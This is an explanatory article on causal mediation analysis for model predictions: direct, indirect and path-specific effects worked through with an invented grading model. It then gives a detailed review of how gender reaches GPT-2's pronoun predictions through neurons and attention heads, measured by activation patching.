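# Direct versus mediated effects of a concept on model predictions

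## Total, direct and mediated effects of a concept

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, trace it to the linear equation models of the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Researchers in the health and social sciences now use it widely, for example to estimate how much of the benefit of quitting smoking comes through lower blood pressure. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to trained models, where the cause is a *concept*, meaning a property of the input that people can name, such as a candidate's gender or the length of an answer, and the outcome is the model's prediction.

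Some of these concepts are *shortcuts*: the model relies on them even though they should not matter for the task. A developer who finds a shortcut will usually try to remove it, and then needs a measurement to show that it is gone. This is difficult because a concept can affect the prediction by several routes at once, and a correction that blocks one route may leave the effect running along another, which is called *rerouting*. Some measurements detect rerouting and others miss it completely.

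### A graph and an invented grader

A causal graph is a diagram with variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects. An arrow shows that one variable may directly affect another, but not how strongly or by what formula. Structural equations specify the formulas, giving each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a chosen value for its variable and leaves the other equations unchanged.

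Suppose a model grades written answers. Let C be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let M be the number of worked examples in the answer. Writers of long answers use some of the extra space for two examples, and writers of short answers include none, so M = 2C. The model gives three points for a long answer and one point for each example, so its score is Y = 3C + M. The graph has arrows from C to M, from C to Y and from M to Y. Only the equation for Y describes the model, since the equation for M describes how people write their answers.

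M(c) is the number of examples the answer would contain with C set to c, and Y(c, m) is the score with C set to c and M set to m. A *counterfactual input* is the answer as it would be after such a change. Y(1, M(0)) is then the score of a long answer with only as many examples as the short version had. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) writes this as one function inside another, where C = 0 goes into the equation for M, and the result goes into the equation for Y together with C = 1.

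For the change from C = 0 to C = 1, the grader gives these values:

| Effect | Formula | Value for 3C + M |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 3 at every m |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The total effect of length is the change in score when an answer gets longer and its number of examples changes as a result. Here, the longer answer gains two examples and the score rises by 5. The controlled direct effect is the change in score from lengthening when the analyst sets the same number of examples for every answer. The natural direct effect is the change when each answer keeps the number of examples it had before lengthening. The natural indirect effect is the change when the answer stays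 short but gets the two examples it would have had if it were long. For a collection of answers, each effect is the average of these changes.

These definitions came from epidemiology. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, find the controlled direct effect in a 1986 paper by Robins. Robins and Greenland (1992) first defined the natural direct effect, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and called it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted their definition and called the effect "natural". Earlier writers on linear models did not need to distinguish controlled from natural direct effects, because the two are equal in a linear model, as they are for this grader.

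Pearl's paper also gave the indirect effect a definition that works outside linear models. Holding variables constant cannot block the direct arrow from C to Y, so no controlled indirect effect exists. Changing M directly does not measure the indirect effect either because, as Cinelli and colleagues point out, this can change Y even when C has no influence on M. For example, this grader adds a point for an extra example whether or not length affects the number of examples.

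### A corrected score and a cancelled one

Suppose the developer doesn't want to reward length and retrains the grader, so that the new score is 2.5M. Length no longer adds to the score directly, so the NDE drops from 3 to 0, as does the CDE at every value of m. A long answer still scores 5 points more than a short one, because the NIE, the effect of length through the examples, has risen from 2 to 5.

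| Score | TE | NDE | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3C + M | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5M | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −2C + M | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Whether 2.5M counts as a failure depends on whether it is fair to reward examples. Pearl discusses a parallel case of discrimination in hiring, where a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". This describes the natural direct effect (NDE), with qualifications as the mediator, so any effect of sex on hiring through qualifications is not at issue. The new grader would pass by this standard, but the NDE alone does not reveal that an example now earns 2.5 points instead of 1, just enough to offset the reduced credit for length.

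The score −2C + M has the opposite problem. It subtracts 2 points for length and adds 2 for the examples, so the total effect is 0 even though both paths are active. In an example Pearl takes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis. Pearl prefers the direct effect here because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. The grader's total effect also depends on the population. Among writers who pad their answers without adding examples, length lowers the score by the full 2 points.

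Ordinary answers here are either short with no examples or long with two. The scoring models 3C + M, 2.5M and 5C all give 0 to the short answers and 5 to the long ones, so grading more ordinary answers cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires constructing a long answer without examples, or a short one with them, and scoring it.

### When the parts do not add up

So far TE has equalled NDE plus NIE. That is a property of linear scores. Let the score be 3C + M + CM, so that each example earns a second point if the answer is long. Then:

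- TE = Y(1, 2) − Y(0, 0) = 7 − 0 = 7
- NDE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 3 − 0 = 3
- NIE = Y(0, 2) − Y(0, 0) = 2 − 0 = 2

Two points are missing because neither natural effect includes the interaction, the bonus that appears only when length and examples change together. The NDE leaves out the change in examples, and the NIE leaves out the change in length. The controlled direct effect now also depends on the number of examples, m. It is 3 + m, so it is 3 for answers without examples and 5 for answers with two.

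Pearl gives an exact identity that holds with or without interaction. Start from the total effect, then subtract and add Y(1, M(0)):

TE = (Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))) + (Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)))

The first bracket is the NDE. Now consider the reverse change, from C = 1 to C = 0. Its natural indirect effect keeps C at 1 and moves M from M(1) to M(0), which gives Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)). That is the second bracket with its sign turned round. Hence

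TE = NDE − NIE of the reverse change.

For the grader, the reverse NIE is 3 − 7 = −4, so the total effect is 3 − (−4) = 7. In a linear model, the reverse NIE is the negative of the NIE, so subtracting it gives the usual sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Different papers use different names for the same effects, which causes much confusion. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe both ways to divide the total effect. One adds a "pure" direct effect to a "total" indirect effect, here 3 + 4. The other adds a "total" direct effect to a "pure" indirect effect, here 5 + 2. Many papers drop the adjectives. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, includes the interaction in the NIE, which makes it 4, where Pearl's is 2. Cinelli and colleagues include the interaction in the NDE, which makes it 5,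 where Pearl's is 3. None of these definitions is wrong, but a published NIE is hard to interpret without knowing which input the model was processing when the mediator changed.

Interaction can also hide an effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug does not work without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treated patient recovers. The corresponding grader has the score CM, with a TE of 2, an NDE of 0 and an NIE of 0, so anyone who reported only the two natural effects would conclude that length did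 not matter.

### Effects along a chosen path

With more than one mediator, a concept can affect the prediction along several routes, and an analyst may care about only some of them. Pearl's *path-specific effect* is the part of the total effect that travels along a chosen set of routes. The analyst computes it by passing the changed values along the arrows in those routes and giving every other arrow the value it carried before the change.

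The grader can have a second mediator, the number of headings H. A long answer gets one heading of its own plus one for each example, so H = C + M, and the score is 3C + M + H. Lengthening the answer now raises the score by 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. To find the path-specific effect from length to examples to headings to score, we keep C at 0 in the equation for H and let M rise to 2, which gives H = 2. We then keep C and M at 0 in the equation for the score and insert H = 2, so this effect is 2. The other three paths contribute 3 (length alone), 2 (examples without headings) and 1 (headings without examples), which brings the total to 8.

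The calculation requires M to be 2 where it feeds the headings and 0 where it feeds the score. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, after work by Avin and colleagues in 2005. This is a serious obstacle when the subjects are people, because, as Pearl notes, such an effect cannot be worked out from data even in models whose background causes are all independent. The obstacle disappears when the equations are known, and a trained model is much closer to that case than a person is.

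### Other concepts and parts of the model as mediators

A direct effect is always defined relative to some mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example with two intermediate variables, Z and V, in which the natural direct effect with respect to Z is the effect "not mediated by Z but still mediated by V". The direct effect therefore includes any route that does not pass through the analyst's chosen mediator.

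Studies of trained models use two kinds of mediator. A *mediating concept* is another property of the input through which the concept being studied acts, as length acts through examples, or age through grey hair. A *mediating component* is a part of the model, such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information between words). The effect of the same edit can be direct with respect to one kind of mediator and mediated with respect to the other.

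Under the original score, 3C + M, lengthening an answer so that the examples follow has a natural direct effect of 3 relative to the examples. Suppose that the network computes this whole score in one last unit, h = 3C + M, and that the output copies h. If h is held at its value for the short answer, the score stays at 0, so relative to h the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 5. The choice of mediator can also increase the direct effect. Under the corrected score, 2.5M, the direct effect is 0 relative to the examples. If some unit in that network responds to length but has no influence on the output, holding that unit fixed changes nothing, and the direct effect relative to it is the full 5.

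A direct effect of zero can therefore result from a network's architecture alone. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) presents a network in which the input can affect the output only through a set of internal concept representations. If those representations are the mediators, the direct effect is zero whatever the model has learned. Whether age, for example, still affects the prediction when hair colour is held fixed cannot be inferred from this result.

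The standard way to measure effects through components is *activation patching*. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers run the model on a base input and on a source input that has the feature of interest, recording the activation at a chosen place in each run. They then run the base input again, replacing the activation at that place with the one from the source. The change in the output is the effect of what that activation carries. Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models this way in 2020, in a study of gender in GPT-2.

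The choice of base input matters when C and M interact, as they do in the grader 3C + M + CM. Suppose this grader has a unit that counts examples. If we run it on the short answer but insert the count from the long one, the score rises from 0 to 2. If we run it on the long answer but insert the count from the short one, the score falls by 4, from 7 to 3. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the two effects differ by exactly the interaction, which is 2 here. They split the total effect into a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and the interaction, which for this grader gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

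In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum that also carries earlier information forward, so information can always bypass any single attention head. The interaction is the change in the head's output, times the change in the information that bypasses it, times the curvature of the rest of the network between the two inputs. For the grader, this is 2 × 1 × 1. The interaction is zero if the later layers behave linearly over that range, and small if the two inputs are nearly alike.

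In real models, the two patching procedures can give very different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each procedure and compared the rankings. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the counterfactual prompt differed more from the original, the correlation was 0.509 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. At 0.15, which heads rank as most important depends mostly on the direction of the patch.

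### Flip-only and propagated edits

Many researchers can't examine a model's internals, or don't want to, so they edit the input instead. They face a similar choice between two kinds of edit. A *flip-only edit* changes one concept and leaves all the others as they were, while a *propagated edit* also changes the concepts that depend on it.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) distinguishes direct, indirect and total effects in image editing. Its generator takes an image and a list of the image's attributes. For a direct effect, the editor changes one attribute and keeps the mediating attributes at their observed values. For an indirect effect, the editor keeps that attribute at its observed value and sets the mediators to the values they would have taken if it had changed. For the total effect, the editor changes the attribute and the mediators together. The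 paper treats the edited image as the outcome and uses it for qualitative debugging, but the same edited images can also be inputs to a classifier or grader.

Padding a short answer with extra words but no examples raises the grader's score, 3C + M, by 3, the natural direct effect. Having the writer redo the answer at length, with examples, raises it by 5, the total effect. Adding two examples to the short answer without lengthening it raises it by 2, the natural indirect effect. With the corrected score, 2.5M, padding has no effect and the full rewrite still adds 5. With −2C + M, padding lowers the score by 2 and the full rewrite leaves it unchanged. A test suite with only flip-only edits would therefore find no effect in the rerouted model, 2.5M, and one with only propagated edits would find none in −2C + M, where the two paths cancel.

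Real edits may change more than the concept. If an editor accidentally adds one example while padding the answer, the score 3C + M rises by 4, which is neither the direct nor the total effect. If padding also makes the prose duller and the grader penalises dullness, the measured direct effect includes that penalty, because the edit didn't hold dullness fixed. When C and M interact, the starting point matters as much as it does for patching. Under 3C + M + CM, padding a short answer with no examples adds 3 points, while shortening a long answer and keeping both its examples subtracts 5. An average over a mixed batch of answers falls between these, depending on how many were long to begin with.

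### The cross-world assumption

Natural effects have been controversial in studies of people since their introduction because they depend on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under condition 1 with the mediator at its value under condition 0. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that observing this outcome would require assigning a subject to condition 0, recording the mediator, and then running a second experiment on the same subject in condition 1 with the mediator set to the recorded value. Except in rare cases, the first assignment rules out the second. For example, a person who has spent a year not smoking cannot repeat that year as a smoker.

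Robins and Greenland showed that randomising only the exposure is not enough to separate direct and indirect effects, even in a trial where each subject gets both conditions in turn. If the exposure and mediator interact, randomising both is still not enough.

Researchers usually compute Pearl's mediation formula, which averages the controlled direct effect over the values of the mediator, weighting each value by how often it occurs under condition 0. This average equals the NDE only if the outcome a person would have under condition 1 with the mediator at m is independent of the mediator value the same person would have under condition 0, perhaps after adjustment for background variables. This *cross-world assumption* relates two situations that can never both occur for one person, and, as Cinelli and colleagues note, no experiment can enforce it or prove it false.

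Robins and colleagues constructed an example in which the cross-world assumption behind the mediation formula fails undetectably. Imagine a trial of ivermectin for river blindness. Researchers assign the drug at random inside the trial, while people outside it choose whether to buy the drug. The drug sometimes provokes an immune reaction that harms the eye, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that can treat the reaction. Outside the trial, people who are keener on medical care take the drug more often, but without the clinic their keenness cannot otherwise help their eyesight. Inside the trial, keener people use the clinic and see better as a result, but their keenness does not affect whether they get the drug. Keenness therefore doesn't confound the relation between drug and eyesight within either setting. It does so across settings, because it influences both whether a person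 would take the drug outside the trial and how well that person would see inside it. The mediation formula then gives the wrong natural direct effect of being in the trial, and no experiment that randomises trial membership and the drug would reveal the error.

Statisticians disagree about what to do. One option is to drop the assumption and accept a range of possible values for the effect. Breum and colleagues show that the best-known bounds never exclude the true value but can be wider than necessary. Another option is to change the question. Robins and colleagues propose splitting the treatment into parts. If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes measures the direct effect without having to observe the same person under two treatments at once. Others replace each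 person's own mediator value with a random draw from the relevant group, which gives "interventional" effects.

Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, object that these substitutes can be nonzero even when, for every person, either the exposure does not change the mediator or the mediator does not change the outcome. Any measure of the indirect effect should be zero in that case. The natural indirect effect always is, but the substitutes are guaranteed to be zero only under extra assumptions that cannot be tested. Researchers studying people must therefore choose between the natural indirect effect, which has the right meaning, and substitutes that an experiment can check.

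This choice does not arise for the components of a trained model. The two-step experiment that Robins and colleagues describe as impossible for most patients can be run on a model, where it is called activation patching. The analyst runs the model on the short answer, records a unit's activation, then runs the same model on the long answer with the recorded value inserted. The first run does not otherwise affect the second. As long as the weights stay fixed, and the analyst either reads off the output probabilities or fixes the random seed, Y(1, M(0)) can be computed for each input separately, with no independence assumption. This holds even when there is a recanting witness, because the analyst can send its value from the first run along one connection and its value from the second along another. However, patching does not guarantee that the resulting mixture of activations resembles any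 that occur in ordinary use.

When a concept has mediators, access to the model is enough to measure its natural direct effect (NDE) but not its total or indirect effect. A clean flip-only edit of length gives the NDE for any answer, because the model can score the edited text and the number of examples under the old length can be counted in the original. The TE and NIE also require M(1), the number of examples the writer would have included in a longer answer. That number depends on how writers behave, so it cannot be found in the grader's weights. Suppose the true equation is M = C, so that the longer answer has one example instead of two. Then the NDE of 3C + M is still 3, but the NIE is 1 and the TE is 4. Suppose instead that answers are long because their writers include examples. Then examples do not mediate the effect of length, a correct propagated edit of length changes nothing else,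 and the total effect of length is 3.

Cinelli and colleagues observe that causal effects and social constructs such as race are so intertwined that they are hard to disentangle even conceptually. To make a propagated edit of race in a job application, someone must first decide which of the applicant's schools, addresses and past employers would have been different.

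## How gender reaches GPT-2's pronoun predictions

GPT-2 is a family of transformer language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The nurse said that", it gives 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues traced this preference through the network in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Their mediators are individual neurons, individual attention heads and groups of either. The direct effect in each experiment is therefore the part of gender's effect on the prediction that does not pass through the chosen neurons or heads.

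### The bias ratio and the two edits

For a prompt u, the measure of bias is

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical word | u) / P(stereotypical word | u)

A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype, and a ratio of 1 means that it favours neither word. The first edit, *set-gender*, replaces the profession with a word that has the opposite gender by definition, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

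TE = y(edited prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

An unbiased model would have a total effect above zero, so zero is not the right target here. Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse". Its ratio of "he" to "she" would be 1, and changing "nurse" to "man" would still raise the ratio to 13.1, because "he" is the correct pronoun for a man. The total effect would be 12.1 without any stereotype. An unbiased model's score also depends on the prompt's wording. When Vig and colleagues put "man" into each of their sentence templates, "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she", so an unbiased model would score anywhere from 2 to 54.

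The second edit, *swap-gender*, changes a pronoun, such as "she" to "he" in the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The two candidate continuations are "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The stereotype links "she" to the nurse. The total effect is again the proportional change in the ratio. A model whose continuation does not depend on the pronoun's gender scores zero, so zero is a sensible target for this edit.

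The researchers measure a neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE) by running "The nurse said that" with the neuron set to its value from "The man said that". For the natural direct effect (NDE), they run "The man said that" with the neuron held at its value from the nurse prompt. As before, they divide each resulting ratio by the original 0.14 and subtract 1.

### Total effects in five sizes of GPT-2

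For the neuron experiments, the researchers combined 17 templates, such as "The [profession] cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For the attention experiments, they used two existing test sets for gender bias in pronoun resolution, Winobias and Winogender. Winobias has 160 usable development examples and 130 test examples, and Winogender has 44 examples. The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion, as well as a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

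| Model | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The random model's effects are small, so most of the bias comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off. On the profession prompts, it has no clear relation to model size, apart from the jump at XL. On these prompts, the logarithm of the total effect correlates moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with how strongly crowd workers associated each profession with one gender.

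For the Winobias and Winogender figures, the researchers filtered the examples separately for each model, dropping every example with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the positive ones. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development examples and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In the distilled model, it raised the average from 0.012 to 0.118. The table therefore shows the size of the effect on examples where the model follows the stereotype, and overstates it for the test set as a whole.

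These numbers also depend on the formula. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures and found the same broad patterns. On Winobias, XL has about nine times the effect of the distilled model under the original ratio, but only 1.3 times under total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024) argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* that such measures have no absolute scale, so researchers can use them to rank effects but not to say how much more biased one model is than another.

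The profession prompts are short and simple. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may carry gender associations, which the experiment does not examine. The researchers also tried a gender-neutral version that changed each profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effects were smaller and more consistent, ranging from 7.5 to 12.5 across the four models from distilled to large, but "they" could refer to a group, so the result is hard to interpret.

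### Why a few prompts can dominate the average

Dividing by the original ratio makes the total effect very sensitive to prompts where that ratio is close to zero. If ten prompts all have a ratio of 10 after the edit, and nine of them start at 0.5, each of those nine has a total effect of 19. If the tenth starts at 0.005, its total effect is 1,999. The average is then 217, and 92% of it comes from the tenth prompt. Doubling that prompt's starting ratio to 0.01, which halves its bias, would lower the average to 117 with no change in the other nine. A drop in the average after debiasing could therefore come from a handful of extreme prompts.

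The same thing happens in the real data, where Vig and colleagues report an average of 129.36 for female-stereotyped professions and 15.16 for male-stereotyped ones in GPT-2 small. They suggest that the first group is more strongly stereotyped. A model with no stereotype would score close to 15, since "woman" and "man" produce average ratios of about 17 and 22 in these templates. Nearly all the measured bias is therefore in the female-stereotyped professions.

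The paper's labels for the two groups are probably swapped. Its list has 26 female-stereotyped professions and 122 male-stereotyped ones, excluding words such as "actress" that are gendered by definition. With the labels as printed, the average over both groups would be about 35, but the paper reports 112. Swapping the labels gives 109, and in all five models the swap gives an average within 3% of the reported one. The large effects would then belong to male-stereotyped professions, for which "she" can be very unlikely, and the paper's explanation would no longer apply.

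### Ten attention heads out of 144

In the attention experiments, the mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each earlier word. The researchers replaced the weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence but not the information itself, so any change in how the model represents the words counts as part of the direct effect.

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. In the paper's example, one of the three strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate, such as the nurse for "she", another to the words just after it, and the third to the other candidate. The randomly initialised model had no such pattern.

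To see how many attention heads were needed to produce the effect, the researchers built up groups of heads in two ways. The *top-k* method takes the heads with the largest individual effects. The *greedy* method repeatedly adds whichever head most increases the group's effect. Replacing ten heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144, and the first six heads that the greedy method chose were all in layers 4 and 5.

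The match shows that the contributions of the other 134 heads roughly cancel, since many of them reduce the indirect effect. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) later found that about half of the heads or neurons in every model they tested raise the bias measure and the other half lower it. A correction that disabled some of the heads that lower the measure could increase the bias, even though those heads are outside the group of ten.

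With all heads as the mediator, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, so in those models most of the effect of the pronoun's gender passes through the attention weights. The paper suggests that the rest may come from the representation of the pronoun itself. For example, "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of who is mentioned earlier.

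The heads' individual indirect effects also add up to nearly their joint effect. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently.

### Neurons: 4.0 separately, 112.3 together

A neuron in this study is one of the numbers that represent a word at a given layer. GPT-2 small has 768 of them per layer. The mediator is the neuron's value at the profession word, and the edit is set-gender. The sum of the separate indirect effects is far below the joint effect at every size:

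| Model | Sum of separate effects | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

The joint figures equal the total effects on the profession prompts by construction. The two prompts differ only in the profession word, so replacing every neuron's activation at that word has the same effect as replacing the word. For the same reason, the direct effect relative to all the neurons is zero, whatever the model has learned.

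Some of the gap between the columns comes from using a ratio, because small multiplications compound. Suppose thousands of neurons each multiplied the ratio by a factor slightly above 1, and no neuron changed another's factor. If their separate effects summed to 4.0, together they would multiply the ratio by about e⁴, or 55. That would be a joint effect of 54, almost half of the 112.3 for GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 large, a sum of 2.1 would compound to a joint effect of only about 7, far short of 96.9, so most of the gap there must have another cause. These are rough checks, because the published figures are averages over many prompts.

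Compounding also helps explain why heads seem so different from neurons. The effects on Winobias are small, and small percentages nearly add. For example, two heads that each raise the ratio by 5% raise it by 10.25% together. The head and neuron experiments used different prompts and different edits, and their total effects in GPT-2 small were 0.25 and 112 respectively, so we can't conclude from them that heads are independent by nature and neurons are not.

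Vig and colleagues also found that about 4% of the neurons have the same effect as all of them together. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites this figure as showing that gender bias in GPT-2 is sparse. Some of this sparsity comes from the architecture. Layer 0 is the word's embedding, its representation before any processing. Replacing all of layer 0 has the same result as replacing the word, so one layer out of 13, or 8% of the neurons, is always enough. The 4% is about half of that, and 57% of the neurons in the 4% are in layers 0 and 1. The finding shows that half an embedding's worth of neurons is enough, but not that there is a small bias module in the network.

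### A small separate effect does not mean an idle component

Changing all the neurons in GPT-2 small together multiplies the ratio by 113, but the average neuron has an indirect effect of only about 0.0004 on its own. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time could easily miss their combined effect and conclude that none of them matters.

In the extreme case, patching either of two neurons alone has no effect, but patching both has the full effect, as with length and examples in the grader with the score CM. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar among attention heads in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model reads a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, and must finish it with the name that appeared only once. Nine heads help it detect the repeated name. When the researchers started from a prompt with no repeated name and restored one of these heads at a time,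 the output barely changed, because the later heads that use the information were still processing the wrong prompt. By this measure, the nine heads ranked between 19th and 139th out of 144. When the researchers started from the original prompt and disrupted one head at a time, all nine ranked in the top 26.

The first of these measures is Pearl's natural indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues also report. A low value means that changing the component alone, with everything else as it was in the original run, makes little difference to the output. It does not show what the component does when other parts of the network also change, as they do when the input itself changes.

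### When the direct and indirect effects add up

Vig and colleagues found that TE was close to NDE plus NIE for attention heads. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the conference version of the study, they call this surprising, since GPT-2 is highly nonlinear. As with the grader, the sum is exact only if there is no interaction. Write z for the head's attention weights. Then the condition is

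y(edited) − y(edited, z from original) = y(original, z from edited) − y(original)

The condition is that changing the head's weights must shift the ratio by the same amount whether the rest of the network is processing "she" or "he". The researchers computed both shifts, divided by the original ratio, for every head and every Winobias example. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The condition therefore holds well on average but less well for individual heads and examples.

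For a single head, this is a weak test. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that the heads' direct effects were much larger than their indirect effects. If a head mediates almost nothing, its NIE is almost zero and its NDE is almost the whole TE, so the two will usually add up to roughly the TE. The sum also holds approximately when all heads change together, which is stronger evidence because the indirect effect is then large.

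Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the small size of the edit, since changing one pronoun moves the activations only a little and so keeps the interaction small. The interaction still affected the ranking of heads. On this gender task in GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions of patching had a correlation of only 0.603. Most heads have effects near zero, where a small interaction can move a head many places. The approximate sum is therefore a reasonable guide to how much the heads mediate together, but it doesn't show that the exact order of individual heads is reliable.

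### Results in other models

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the study on Transformer-XL and XLNet, also using them as next-word predictors. In both, a few heads again carried most of the indirect effect, and the direct and indirect effects again nearly added up to the total effect. The neuron results were less consistent. In GPT-2 the effect is strongest in the embedding and drops sharply after it, but none of the other models had this pattern. Vig and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

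Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa fill in a hidden word instead of continuing a text, so there is no single right way to score the continuations of several words in Winobias. Any scoring scheme has to specify which words to hide while scoring each one. Across the six schemes the researchers tried, the total effect in BERT-large ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, and its indirect effects looked concentrated in a few heads under one scheme but not under another.

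Bias also varied less consistently with model size. RoBERTa-large had a smaller effect on Winobias than RoBERTa-base under one scoring scheme (0.40 against 0.81) and a larger one under another (0.99 against 0.40). On the profession prompts, where the model predicts a single word, the larger versions of both BERT and RoBERTa had smaller effects than the base versions. The authors suspect that scoring explains why masked models differ from GPT-2, but it cannot explain the result on the profession prompts.

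### Searching for sets of components

If separate effects do not predict joint ones, researchers have to test sets of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within it. These terms can be large and negative. In the name task, replacing the activations of 26 important heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the 26 alone.

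Testing every set is impossible, since there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads from 144. Several recent methods instead adjust all the components at once and keep the most useful ones. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), for example, describes patching heads one at a time, then learning a mask that selects a small set of them jointly.

Yan and colleagues applied this approach to the same gender data. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps its original activation, 1 inserts the one from the edited prompt, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to increase the bias effect. Penalties that grow during the search push the numbers towards 0 or 1 and remove components until the set is small enough. The method can miss the best set, but on GPT-2 medium with Winogender it took about a minute and a half,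 compared with almost three minutes for top-k and six hours for greedy selection.

The table gives the effect on Winobias of the best set of heads each method found when it could use 40% of them. The researchers left out greedy results that would have taken more than two days to compute.

| Model | Top-k | Greedy | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.404 |
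| GPT-2 XL | 0.539 | – | 0.576 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 | – | 2.747 |

In GPT-2, choosing heads by their separate effects (top-k) loses little, consistent with the near-additivity in the 2020 study. In Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B, the joint search found a set with more than six times the effect of the top-k set. On Winogender, the top-k effect in this model fell from 0.450 with 10% of heads to 0.366 with 40%. Heads in other models therefore may not act as independently as they do in GPT-2.

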